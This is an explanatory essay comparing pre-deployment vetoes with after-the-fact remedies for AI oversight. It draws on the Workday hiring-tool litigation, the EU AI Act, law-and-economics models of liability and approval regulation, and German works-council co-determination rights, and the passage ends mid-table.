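# Veto before deployment and remedy after harm: two designs for AI oversight

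## The two designs and the failures they are meant to catch

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the rules and powers by which regulators, courts, workers and the public can check what the makers and users of AI systems do. A prospective veto is the power to stop an organisation from putting a system into use, or to allow it only with changes. Retrospective remedies apply once the system is in use, and may let people it harms get a decision changed, collect compensation or force the system out of use. Medicines and cars have long had both kinds of control, but lawmakers are still deciding how much of each to use for AI.

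Software that screens job applications is a good example for comparing both designs. Workday, an American company, sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Three of its features have been disputed in court, as Bot Mutiny reported in *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third points recruiters to past applicants. Each employer decides whether to switch them on. In 2023 a job seeker, Derek Mobley, sued Workday, alleging that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability.

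In the United States, hardly anyone outside the companies that sold and bought the software could have stopped it before deployment. No federal agency licenses hiring software, and applicants have no say in what an employer buys. New York City requires audits of automated hiring decisions, as Kaminski (2023) notes in *The Developing Law of AI*, but an audit does not carry the power to refuse the software.

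The European Union looks stricter on paper because the EU AI Act, its general law on AI, classes tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as "high-risk" and makes their makers meet a set of requirements before sale. Makers check their own compliance under the "internal control" procedure in Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 43*, which does not involve a notified body (an officially accredited outside examiner). These duties do not bind anyone yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives their new starting date as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities as reasons for the delay.

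German works councils, the elected bodies that represent a company's staff, have the nearest thing to a veto over hiring tools. They have a mandatory right of co-determination when an employer introduces such tools, according to a vendor's guide, Compound's *EU AI Act recruitment AI compliance Germany*. But works councils represent current employees, not outside applicants.

After a rejection, the applicant has more options, at least in principle. She can appeal by asking the employer to re-examine her application and change the result. In the EU, *Article 86*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, would help her prepare. If the decision significantly affects her, she can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role in it, though not a different decision. She can also bring a claim to enforce liability, a legal duty to pay for harm caused. Or the product may be recalled, which means the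 maker corrects or removes something already on the market, either voluntarily or because a regulator orders it. The definition of recall in the EU AI Act's *Article 3* includes disabling a system, and a software recall will often take that form.

Mobley took the liability route, which is slow. The court did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, but it accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed over to it their usual work of rejecting and advancing candidates, as the law firm Akin Gump explains in *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). In May 2025 the judge, Rita Lin, provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. In November 2026 Workday asked her to break up that group and refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.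 More than three years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminated.

Workday said in its own filings that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in the relevant period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). Nobody has published a count of how many of these AI rejected.

### Four questions

The two designs differ in who holds the power, when they can use it, what happens if nobody acts, and who has to prove what.

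A prospective veto belongs to a regulator or to the people a system will affect, who often exercise it through a representative body. Retrospective remedies are available to a wider range of parties. The person a decision concerns can appeal it, anyone with a legally recognised loss can claim damages, and regulators and makers handle recalls.

A veto operates before deployment and a remedy after it, but "deployment" is an imprecise term. The EU AI Act distinguishes "placing on the market", the first supply of a system, from "putting into service", its first use. A real-world trial that meets the Act's rules for such trials counts as neither. A veto that applied only to market entry would therefore not cover earlier trials or later updates.

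The designs differ most in what happens when nobody acts. If a system needs consent before deployment and whoever must give it is busy, short of money or undecided, the system is not deployed. If the only control is a remedy and nobody complains, the system keeps running and the people it harmed bear the losses. A legislature can reverse the first default, for example by giving a regulator sixty days to object and treating silence as approval. The regulator still has a veto, but the system can now be deployed if the regulator does nothing.

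The two designs place the burden of proof on different parties. Where a veto exists, the maker has to persuade its holder. A regulator usually has to give reasons for a refusal, while a person whose consent the law requires can simply say no. Under liability, the claimant has to prove the case. In the Workday litigation, for example, applicants must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them to belong to the group bringing the age claims. Workday argues that no evidence of this exists for the overwhelming majority. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages. It also says that applicants report the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.

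These are a defendant's arguments, and Judge Lin has yet to rule on them. The plaintiffs also can't obtain some evidence that might bear on them. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had curated it, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A regulator with a veto could have required test results before allowing release.

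### Powers that resemble a veto

Two other powers apply before deployment and are easy to mistake for a veto. One is a consultation right, which is a right to information and a hearing without the power to refuse. Suppose staff representatives object to a screening tool and the employer installs it anyway. The employer has broken the law if the representatives held a veto, but if they held only a consultation right, the employer just had to inform them and listen, and the tool stays.

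The other is prior review, in which a regulator or an accredited body examines a system before release. Review produces knowledge about the system, but it can stop a release only if the reviewer, or somebody who reads the review, may refuse it. In the EU, hiring tools go through conformity assessment, the Act's term for the process of demonstrating whether a system meets its requirements. The maker of a hiring tool carries out this assessment itself, so the procedure is not prior review in this sense. No outsider has to examine the tool before sale, so none gets the chance to refuse it.

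Reviewers also tend to assume that the product will go ahead, although a veto at least allows them to reject it. Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, describes most of the new AI law as risk regulation, which consists of rules, often under an expert agency, meant to reduce harm across society while keeping a technology's benefits. She contrasts this with bans, which aim to prevent harm altogether, and with liability, which compensates individuals. She objects that risk regulation is based on the assumption that people can and should fix the technology in order to use it, and seldom addresses whether they should use it at all.

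In practice, the line between a veto and weaker powers is blurred. A regulator who keeps asking for more tests can hold up a product as effectively as one who refuses it, and staff with only a right to a hearing can delay an employer by months. Some refusals, meanwhile, block less than they seem to. In a real-world trial under the AI Act, informed consent means a person's voluntary agreement to take part in that particular trial, so the trial can continue with other people if someone refuses.

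### Consent and compensation

The legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed worked out the logic behind the two designs in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), while writing about land, accidents and pollution. When two people's interests conflict, say because Taney likes noise and his neighbour Marshall likes silence, the law has to decide who prevails. Calabresi and Melamed call the winner's right an entitlement. The law makes this decision even when it doesn't intervene. If it leaves the cost of a car accident with the victim, it has in effect entitled the driver to cause that cost without paying.

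The state then has to choose how to protect the entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants it must buy it from the holder at a price they both accept, so the rule "gives the seller a veto if the buyer does not offer enough". Under a liability rule, others may take or destroy the entitlement as long as they pay a value set by a court or another public body. The holder gets no more than that value, even if he would have asked for more.

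A veto over an AI system is a property rule in this sense, because it makes release depend on consent. If applicants' representatives could refuse a screening tool, the employer would have to offer terms they accepted, not just terms a court would consider fair. Those terms might include a human reading of every application the software ranked low. If applicants can only sue for damages, the employer can install the tool first, and a judge later decides how much it owes for any harm.

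Calabresi and Melamed use an invented tract of land called Guidacres to explain why anyone would settle for the weaker protection. Guidacres is divided equally among 1,000 owners, who each value their parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in all. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would pay an average of $100 each for a park there, or $10 million in all. A sale at any price in between would leave both sides better off. But each owner can guess that the town has money to spare, and if enough of them hold out for more than $10,000, the total passes $10 million and the town gets no park. Under a liability rule, the government avoids this problem by taking the land and paying a price it has set. This harms people like an owner with a sentimental attachment to his parcel, who would not have sold for less than $12,000 but receives the market value.

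Consent is even harder to get for accidents, because a driver cannot find everyone he might hit and negotiate compensation for their injuries in advance. A polluter knows what he will do and often whom it will hurt, but bargaining with thousands of neighbours may still fail. Hiring software seems closer to the polluter's case. Its maker knows roughly which people it will score, but not their names, and could bargain with them only through a representative.

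The law can favour either neighbour in a pollution dispute, and it can protect that neighbour by requiring either consent or compensation. This makes four rules possible, and each has a counterpart for a hiring tool.

| Rule | Pollution | Hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marshall can forbid Taney to pollute | Applicants' representatives can refuse the tool |
| 2 | Taney may pollute but owes Marshall damages | The employer may use the tool but owes damages to applicants it harms |
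| 3 | Taney may pollute unless Marshall pays him to stop | The employer may use the tool unless applicants pay it to stop |
| 4 | Marshall can stop Taney but must compensate him | Applicants' representatives can stop the tool but must cover the employer's loss |

Legal writers before Calabresi and Melamed had generally worked with the first three rules. Rule 4 grants a veto, but whoever uses it to stop a useful activity must pay the cost of stopping it.

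A regulator's refusal fits the scheme less well. Staff or applicants might trade their consent for better terms, but a regulator is not supposed to sell its approval. A flat ban is closer to what the two scholars call inalienability, where the law forbids a transfer even between a willing buyer and seller. They defend such bans for deals that hurt many outsiders and for harms on which nobody can put an acceptable price. If Taney sells his land to a polluter, all the neighbours lose. If their combined loss clearly exceeds what any polluter would pay, forbidding the sale costs less than calculating the compensation. They also warn that most entitlements are mixed. The same house can be protected by a property rule against private buyers and a liability rule against a government that needs the land, and its owner can be barred from selling it while drunk.

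### Eight kinds of failure

How well a veto or a remedy performs depends on what goes wrong. One fault can belong to several of the eight kinds of failure below. In June 2026 Judge Lin ruled that Workday must face a claim that its software can weed out applicants by "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in employment history (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). If the claim is true, this one fault could be a defect that a test would have found, a wrong decision about one person who had been ill, and a slight disadvantage to thousands of others.

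1. Defects that tests could find. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that face recognition programs trained on white men's faces were notably bad at identifying black women, an example that Kaminski uses.
2. Failures that appear only in use. Recruiters with too many applications stop reading any that the software ranks below the top fifty, although its maker meant the ranking as a hint.
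3. Failures caused by later changes to the system or its setting. An employer takes a tool that its maker assessed for sorting applications and starts using it to decide promotions.
4. Errors in single decisions. In Houston, a teacher whose algorithmic performance score was wrong could lose the job over it and had no meaningful way to check the calculation, as the policy institute Chatham House recounts.
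5. Small harms spread over many people. A British supermarket chain scanned the faces of all its visitors, according to a complaint that the campaign group Big Brother Watch made in 2022.
6. Irreversible or very large harm. An AI system that controls part of a power network fails, and people who depend on electrical medical equipment die.
7. Harm during development or testing, before any release. South Wales Police tried out live face recognition on people attending public events, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the police had no proper legal basis for it.
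8. Loss from false refusal or delay. A screening tool that would have chosen more fairly than the recruiters it was to replace never goes into use, and the applicants it would have shortlisted do not find out.

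## When liability is enough and when prior control is needed: the economic models

Economists usually start from liability. If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will keep spending on safety as long as an extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm (the size of the harm multiplied by its probability). No regulator has to work out which precautions the company needs. Prior control is worth its cost only where liability fails to give companies this incentive.

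Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that decide which control works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party causing harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue, and how much each system costs to run. For hiring software, the result is mixed. Its maker knows far more about it than a regulator does, which favours liability, and a large vendor can probably pay. But a rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection, so many people with a good claim will never bring one, which favours regulation. Running costs favour liability, because a court deals only with harm that somebody has complained about, while a regulator that reviews every product before sale must also pay to review the harmless ones.

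Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, thought existing law broadly followed these factors. The law leaves the typical accident mainly to the courts and directly constrains activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

### Companies that cannot pay

Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the full damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) showed that liability beyond a party's assets does not affect its incentives. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability.

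The gap widens as the possible harm grows. Suppose an AI company with $100 million in assets runs a system with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The company could cut that chance to 0.2% by spending $5 million.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to everyone | $10 million | $2 million | $8 million |
| Expected damages the company pays | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.8 million |

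The precaution costs $5 million and saves $8 million, so the company ought to buy it. But the company won't, because it would save only $0.8 million itself. It would need assets of about $625 million to break even on the precaution.

The legal standard makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took too little care, so a company that takes the precaution owes nothing. That raises the saving in the example to $1 million, which is still far too little, though the assets the company would need fall to $500 million.

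Limited assets also distort the decision whether to run the system at all. Even with the precaution, the system costs society an expected $7 million, including the cost of the precaution. The company expects to lose only $1 million if it skips the precaution, so it will run the system for any profit above that. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such a company also has little reason to buy full liability insurance, since most of the premium would cover losses it would not otherwise have to pay.

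A low chance of a lawsuit has the same effect as low assets. If the AI company had plenty of money but victims sued only half the time, it would expect the precaution to save it $4 million and would again skip it. Liability can therefore fail when a rich company's system does small harms to many people, or when a small company's system could do one enormous harm.

Prior control does not depend on what the company owns. If a regulator refuses to allow the system until the company has taken the precaution, a poor company has to take it just like a rich one. But the regulator has to know that this precaution is worth $5 million for this system.

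### A standard and a lawsuit together

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) weighs the regulator's ignorance against the weakness of liability. In the model, each company knows how much harm its own accident would cause, but the regulator knows only the distribution of harm across companies. The regulator therefore has to set a single standard of care that every company must meet before operating. The best such standard suits a company of average risk, so it makes safer companies spend too much on care and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

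Under liability, companies adjust their care to the risk they each pose, but all of them take too little care if their assets are limited or victims don't always sue.

A small example shows how liability and prior control work together. Two companies each face an accident probability of 10% divided by (1 + *x*), where *x* is the company's spending on care in millions of dollars. An accident would do $40 million of harm at the first company and $1,960 million at the second. Both can pay for the harm, but only a quarter of victims sue. The total cost in the last column is the two companies' combined spending on care plus their combined expected harm.

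| Policy | First company spends | Second company spends | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 13 | 30 |
| Liability alone | 0 | 6 | 38 |
| One standard of 9 for both | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| A standard of 1, plus liability | 1 | 6 | 37 |

The standard and the lawsuits do equally badly alone. Combining them works slightly better because the regulator can set a low standard that suits the safer company and rely on liability to push the other company beyond it. If half of victims sued, the combination would cost 31.7, while the standard alone would still cost 38.

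Shavell proved that this holds generally, with two exceptions. Liability alone is ideal if companies can always pay and victims always sue. Liability adds nothing to a standard if its incentive is too weak to make any company do more than the standard requires, which would happen in the example if only one victim in twenty-five sued.

The result is a good argument for using both designs, but it concerns a single standard for everyone. A regulator that examined each AI system separately would know more than the regulator in Shavell's model, but would also cost more to run. Shavell also considered a regulator that knows something companies don't, such as a danger common to a whole technology. If companies underestimate that danger, the threat of damages gives them even less incentive to take care, which strengthens the case for a standard.

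### Testing, launching and withdrawing

In Shavell's basic model, every company knows how much harm it could do. The maker of a new AI system often doesn't know how much harm the system could do, and neither does the regulator. They find out by testing the system and then watching it in use.

Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) modelled this process in *Regulation with Experimentation*. In their model, a product is either good or bad for society. Everyone assigns the same probability to its being good and revises that probability as evidence arrives. If the probability is 70% and a test gives a result twice as likely for a good product as for a bad one, it rises to 82%. A result twice as likely for a bad product would instead lower it from 70% to 54%.

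Before launch, evidence comes from tests that cost money. After launch it comes without a direct charge, but if the product is bad, it does harm while the evidence builds up. An ideal planner would handle this with three cut-offs:

- Abandon: if the belief falls this low during testing, stop testing and drop the product.
- Adopt: if the belief rises this high during testing, launch the product.
- Withdraw: if the belief falls this low after launch, take the product off the market.

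The adoption cut-off is the highest of the three and the abandonment cut-off is the lowest. Suppose a good product is worth 10 a year to society and a bad one costs 30 a year. If the chance that a product is good is 75%, the expected gain and loss cancel out. The planner would still leave the product on sale if the chance were somewhat lower, because sales keep producing evidence and the product might turn out to be good. Below the withdrawal cut-off, the product is not worth having on the market, though it may still be worth testing.

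Suppose a company earns 4 a year whether the product is good or bad, so without regulation it would launch at once and never withdraw. The remaining 6 of a good product's value goes to other people, and the size of this outside benefit determines which control works best.

Under liability, the company makes all three decisions but has to pay whenever the product is bad. If it received the full 10 from a good product, making it pay for the full harm would lead it to make the same decisions as the planner. But it gains only 4, against a loss of 30 under full compensation, so it would break even only if it were 88% sure the product was good. It would therefore withdraw products that society would rather keep.

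A court could lower the damages until the company gained 4 or lost 12, the same ratio as society's 10 and 30. The company would then withdraw at the right moment. But its stakes would be 40% of society's, while its tests would cost as much as before, so it would test too little. It would drop promising products too early and launch others on too little evidence. Henry and colleagues show that both errors remain even at the best level of damages.

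If a regulator can order withdrawal but nobody pays damages, the company earns its 4 a year until the order comes. A launch is worth more to it than under liability, so it keeps testing doubtful products for longer. Without damages to pay, it has an incentive to launch early, but it also has a reason to wait, because a product launched on weak evidence may soon be withdrawn. If its launch point is well above the withdrawal point, the incentive to launch early is stronger, and the company launches earlier than it would under liability.

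Under authorization, the regulator controls both launch and withdrawal, and the company decides only how long to keep testing. If the company captures most of a good product's value, it tests for too long, hoping for a lucky run of results, because it loses nothing if a bad product is approved. If most of the value goes to others, it stops testing too soon.

Henry and colleagues then asked what a state should do if it could use every tool. For products with small outside benefits, it should set the approval and withdrawal cut-offs where the planner would and add some liability to discourage excessive testing. For products with large outside benefits, it should drop liability altogether. This is their economic case for pre-emption, the rule that a regulator's approval bars certain later lawsuits. The state should also require less evidence to approve these products, and more evidence to withdraw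 them, than the planner would, so that companies have a reason to keep testing.

They recommend lenient authorization in this sense, but only for a regulator backed by a liability system. If approval is the only tool and outside benefits are small, they find that the regulator should be stricter than the planner.

Henry and colleagues see the same pattern in aviation, where American regulators let manufacturers certify much of their own work. One manufacturer approved 90% of the design decisions for its own aircraft, and the Boeing 737 MAX took 394 days from first flight to certification. The 737 MAX is an uncomfortable example because two of these planes crashed and the United States then grounded them all. In practice, regulation may also be lenient because the agency lacks expertise or is too close to the industry. Henry and colleagues acknowledge both problems but leave them out of their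 model, in which the regulator maximises social welfare.

The model makes other assumptions that matter for AI: test results are public, so a company can't hide a bad one; harm builds up gradually and stops when the product is withdrawn; the company can pay whatever damages the state sets; and the regulator can commit in advance to its cut-offs. Subsidies for testing would weaken the case for leniency, because the state could then encourage research without lowering the standard for approval. The advice is better suited to a medical AI tool that helps many patients and that a hospital can switch off than to a system that could do most of its damage in one day.

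### The price of undoing

Withdrawal costs nothing in the basic model of Henry and colleagues. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) adds a cost. The regulator first decides whether to allow an activity with uncertain effects. If it does, it learns the true effects after a while and can then order the firm to undo the activity. In this model, if the firm wants to go ahead, the regulator should block the activity in advance only if it expects more harm than good and undoing the activity later would cost more than a certain amount.

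Take an AI system that brings a total benefit of 10 with probability 0.7 and a total harm of 30 with probability 0.3. If nobody can reverse its release, approval is worth

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2

and the regulator should refuse. Seven times in ten this will be a false refusal, meaning that the regulator has blocked a system that would have done more good than harm. Now suppose that the regulator can stop a harmful system after a tenth of the harm, at no cost. Approval is worth

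0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.1

and the regulator should allow the same system it would otherwise have refused.

Approval is worth less if withdrawing the system is costly. The maker pays this cost, but the regulator has to count it because the maker's losses are part of social welfare. The cost arises only if the system turns out to be harmful, so each unit of it lowers the value of approval by 0.3. Approval stops being worthwhile once withdrawal costs more than about 20.3. If the cost is between 20.3 and 27, the regulator would still withdraw a harmful system, because doing so would prevent 27 units of harm, but it would have done better to refuse the system at the start. Above 27, withdrawal costs more than it saves, so the system stays in use and approval is worth −2 again.

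Speed matters as much as cost. The table gives the value of approval for different combinations.

| Share of the harm done before the regulator can stop it | Undoing costs 0 | Undoing costs 10 | Undoing costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.1 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 1.3 | −1.7 |
| 50% | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2.0 |

These calculations assume, as Ottaviani and Wickelgren do, that the regulator always learns the truth. Real regulators depend on post-market surveillance, which collects evidence about a product's failures once it is in use and can miss a harmful system entirely. If the regulator can undo an approval for free after a tenth of the harm has occurred, surveillance has to catch at least a quarter of harmful systems for approval to be worthwhile. If undoing it costs 10, surveillance has to catch about 39%.

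Ottaviani and Wickelgren show that greater uncertainty can strengthen the case for letting an activity start, contrary to the usual instinct for caution. If the system had a possible benefit of 40 and a possible harm of 100, with the same probabilities as before, approving it with no means of reversal would still be worth −2. If the regulator could stop it at no cost after a tenth of the harm, approval would be worth 25, because the regulator would keep the larger benefit and prevent most of the larger harm. This works only if the worst outcomes are as easy to stop as the mild ones, and they may well not be when a failing AI system controls part of a power network.

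The power to undo can also deter useful projects. Suppose the maker expects a profit of 3 if the system stays in use, and has to pay the cost of 10 if the regulator orders it withdrawn. The maker expects to lose about 0.8, so it never launches a system that would have been worth 3.1 to society. The state could prevent this by compensating the maker for a withdrawal. That amounts to Calabresi and Melamed's rule 4, under which whoever stops a useful activity pays for doing so. If compensation is impossible, the regulator may do better to promise a more lenient standard for withdrawal. For activities that it expects to do more good than harm even if it could not undo them, it may do better to promise no later review at all.

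Firms can also influence the cost of undoing. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that a firm that chooses this cost itself will set it above the socially best level if the regulator cannot commit in advance. They suggest that Facebook made a breakup costlier by beginning to integrate its platform with WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2014 with regulators' approval. In the example, if a maker raised the cost from 10 to 28, the regulator would not withdraw even a harmful system. An employer that dismisses its recruiters after installing screening software also raises the cost, even if it doesn't mean to.

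The threat of later review can also improve behaviour. A firm may hold back from its most profitable conduct to persuade the regulator to leave its product alone, and Ottaviani and Wickelgren think WhatsApp could have limited message forwarding for this reason. The effect depends on the firm's interests roughly matching society's. If a product earns most when it does most harm, the regulator learns little from the firm's good behaviour.

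### Three models of AI regulation

In all the models so far, either the regulator and the company agree about the risk once they have seen the same evidence, or the company knows its own risk better. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, start instead from honest disagreement between AI developers and their critics. In their model, that disagreement is enough to make liability fail, even for a company that can pay everything it owes.

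Suppose a system would earn its developer $5 million but would cause $100 million of harm if it went wrong. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance of that harm, and the developer thinks there is a 1% chance. The developer expects to pay $1 million in damages, so it releases the system. By the regulator's estimate, the expected damages are $10 million, so the release is a mistake.

The regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. If the regulator knows the developer's beliefs, this tax can correct the final decision to release or withhold the system. But an optimistic developer would still want to run too large a test beforehand, because it expects the test to end in a profitable release more often than the regulator does. The tax would have to be adjusted further for the developer's optimism, and developers would have a reason to pretend to be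 pessimistic to lower their tax.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage solution, the regulator allows a full release if its expected benefits already exceed its expected harm. Otherwise, the regulator lets the developer release the system to a limited number of users. It chooses that number by weighing what it can learn from the test against the harm the test may do to other people. After seeing the results, it either approves a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. If release is irreversible, such testing has no value, and the regulator should forbid any system that it expects to do more harm than good.

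Developers sometimes restrict a release voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of the testing they have in mind. In their economic model, an unregulated developer may run such a test, but on more people than the planner would choose, because it ignores most of the harm to others.

The two-stage policy also works when liability is limited, a case the paper studies separately, assuming that the developer and regulator agree about the risks. A developer that can't pay for a disaster still has to obey a limit on the number of users. The result extends the judgment-proof problem. Liability can deter a company too little because the company can't pay for the harm or because it is too optimistic about the risks, and prior control can deal with both.

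But Guerreiro and colleagues have partly built the regulator's advantage into their model. They measure social welfare by the regulator's beliefs and assume that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. If the optimists are right, the same policy produces false refusals that the model does not count. They note that experts disagree about the danger. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google to speak about AI's dangers, while Yann LeCun, a fellow Turing Award winner, called such fears overblown. A court that waits for harm does not have to decide in advance which of them is right.

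A test before release is useful only if somebody has a reason to look for harm. In *Regulation and responsible innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus studied a company that must divide its resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers. Money spent on investigation reduces the chance that the product will succeed. The regulator can act only once the product is on the market. If the regulator knows the harm, it can ban the product or allow it and impose a fine. If it doesn't, it can investigate, or try to ban the product without proof.

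Figueroa and colleagues found a set of fines, investigation budgets and powers to ban that would lead this regulator to make efficient decisions after launch. But they also found that the same set would leave the company with no reason to investigate harm.

Their argument depends on the size of the expected harm. If it is moderate, an efficient regulator allows a product whose harm remains unknown. The company then has no reason to investigate early, because finding harm could only lead to a fine. If the expected harm is large, an efficient regulator bans such a product, which ought to give the company a strong reason to investigate. But for the regulator's decisions to be efficient in this case, the fines for known harm have to take all of the company's profit, so the company earns nothing whether it investigates or not.

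To get companies to investigate, a state has to accept some bad decisions by the regulator, such as banning probably safe products without proof of harm or setting fines too low for dangerous ones. The state can easily induce too much investigation this way. Suppose the chance of developing the product successfully equals the share of resources the company spends on development. If the regulator bans every product of unknown harm without investigating, and lets the company keep some profit when the harm is known and tolerable, the company will spend half its resources looking for harm. Figueroa and colleagues show that such a regime produces more investigation than society should want.

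They mention an OpenAI team that managed long-term risks. The company promised the team 20% of its computing resources but never provided them, and later disbanded the team. In the model, competition makes each company investigate less, though several companies together may still investigate more than a monopolist would.

The finding is probably too pessimistic for software. Figueroa and colleagues consider products that a company cannot easily modify, such as asbestos or lead paint. A company that finds bias in its hiring tool can often retrain the tool before selling it, which gives it a reason to test that the company in their model lacks. They also assume that whatever the company finds becomes public, whereas Workday's lawyers kept its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs. A company that can withhold its results may test more freely, but its tests do not help anyone outside it.

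Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, are more hopeful about what a regulator can learn before release. They distinguish rules that apply before a developer trains a model, such as a ban on using race as an input; rules about the trained model before deployment, such as a requirement that it pass a test on sample applicants; and rules about outcomes after deployment, such as a penalty for unequal hiring rates.

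The middle stage makes algorithms unusual. A regulator can run a trained model on thousands of invented applications, whereas nobody can inspect all of a human recruiter's future decisions before she starts work. The regulator can then judge what the developer did without blaming the developer for bad luck. For example, a lender whose borrowers default in a recession may have used a sensible model.

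Gillis and colleagues analyze a lender that chooses between a risky model, under which it lends to many people, and a conservative one. The lender always earns more from the risky model. The regulator prefers the risky model in good times, when it widens access to credit, and the conservative one in bad times, when marginal borrowers can't repay. Good and bad times are equally likely overall. In a quarter of cases, the training data show that bad times are certain. In the rest, the chance of good times is two-thirds.

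| Control | Expected value to the regulator | Expected profit of the lender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy penalty for any bad outcome | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit of the model before deployment | 2.75, less the cost of an audit | 3.75 |
| Audit only after a bad outcome | 2.75, less a quarter of the cost | 3.75 |

Forbidding the lender to use the warning in the data would not help, because the lender would still choose the risky model. A heavy penalty scares the lender into always choosing the conservative model, which lowers the lender's profit without benefiting the regulator. An audit lets the regulator require the conservative model only when the data justify it.

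It is cheaper to audit only after a bad outcome. The lender knows that the regulator may later compare its choice with the data the lender had, so it chooses properly from the start, and the regulator has to audit only a quarter of the time. This works only if the penalty matters to the lender, so Gillis and colleagues recommend checking before deployment where the scope for later punishment is small. A company's assets therefore matter here as well.

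The table slightly overstates the case for audits. Gillis and colleagues point out that a lighter penalty for bad outcomes, one that cut the lender's profit to zero, would produce the right choices in this example without an audit. But a regulator would need to know the numbers to set that penalty, and it would stop working if the data were less clear. When a model is too complex to describe fully, the regulator sees only a summary, and an audit is useless if that summary leaves out whatever the regulator and the company disagree about.

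### Rival states, unequal harm and other people's vetoes

Guerreiro and colleagues confine their analysis to one country and say that harm across borders calls for international cooperation. Rivalry between states can reverse the answer. Suppose that the irreversible system from the earlier example does the same harm wherever anyone deploys it, and that a rival state will deploy it in any case. A country that refuses the system still faces the expected harm of 9 but gives up the expected benefit of 7, so it ends up at −9 instead of the −2 it would get by approving. Every other country has the same incentive to approve, although all of them would be better off if they refused together.

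The models also contain little about who bears the harm. In Guerreiro and colleagues' version, all households are identical and the state can move money between households and the developer without loss, so only the total matters. But an employer that saves money on recruiters does not pay the applicants it rejects. The regulator in Gillis and colleagues' model can care about fairness, and the one in Figueroa and colleagues' model puts consumers ahead of profits. In both, though, the regulator decides how much weight to give the people affected.

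In all of these models, the people affected can sue as victims or decline to buy as consumers, but they can't refuse a system themselves. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, households can avoid the harm from using an AI system by not buying it, but they can't avoid harm from other people's use of it. Job applicants are in the same position when an employer uses an AI system to assess them.

A veto held by these people would work differently from a regulator's. In the reversible example, approval was worth 6.1, the expected benefit of 7 minus the expected harm of 0.9. If employers get all the benefit and staff bear all the harm, a body representing the staff has good reason to refuse a system that a regulator should approve. It has good reason to accept, though, if the employers offer better terms worth more than 0.9, and they could offer up to 7 without losing by the deal. Like the thousand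 owners of Guidacres, the staff can make that bargain only if somebody can negotiate for all of them.

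## Vetoes and consultation rights held by the people affected

In German and French companies, an elected works council can negotiate for the whole workforce. A German employer needs the council's agreement before it uses certain kinds of software. A French employer only has to ask for the council's opinion, but French judges have made companies switch off AI tools until they had consulted the council.

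### Germany: the employer cannot go ahead alone

Section 87(1) of the German Works Constitution Act lists fourteen matters that the employer and the works council must decide together, a right called co-determination. Number 6 is the one that applies to most AI. It covers "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English text.

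The Federal Labour Court reads the word "designed" broadly and asks only whether the device is suitable for monitoring, not whether the employer intends to monitor people, as the law firm Noerr explains in *Can the works council act as an employer?* This covers a great deal of software, because most programs record who did what and when. For example, if Microsoft's Copilot assistant writes the minutes of a meeting, anyone can see which participant said what, as the law firm CMS points out in *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*. Good motives don't exempt the employer. During Covid, a company used camera images to check that its staff kept their distance from each other, and a German court found that it had violated the works council's rights, according to the employers' organisation IOE.

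This veto applies to tools that can be used to monitor staff, regardless of how much harm they can do. Under number 6, even a flawless transcription tool needs the council's agreement, while a tool that gives nurses bad advice does not if it keeps no record of who asked. Other sections of the Act cover some of what number 6 leaves out, but several give the council much less power.

| What the employer plans | What the works council can do |
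|---|---|
| Software that can monitor staff (section 87) | Withhold agreement |
| General criteria for assessing staff (section 94) | Withhold agreement |
| Guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, including any drafted with AI (section 95) | Withhold agreement |
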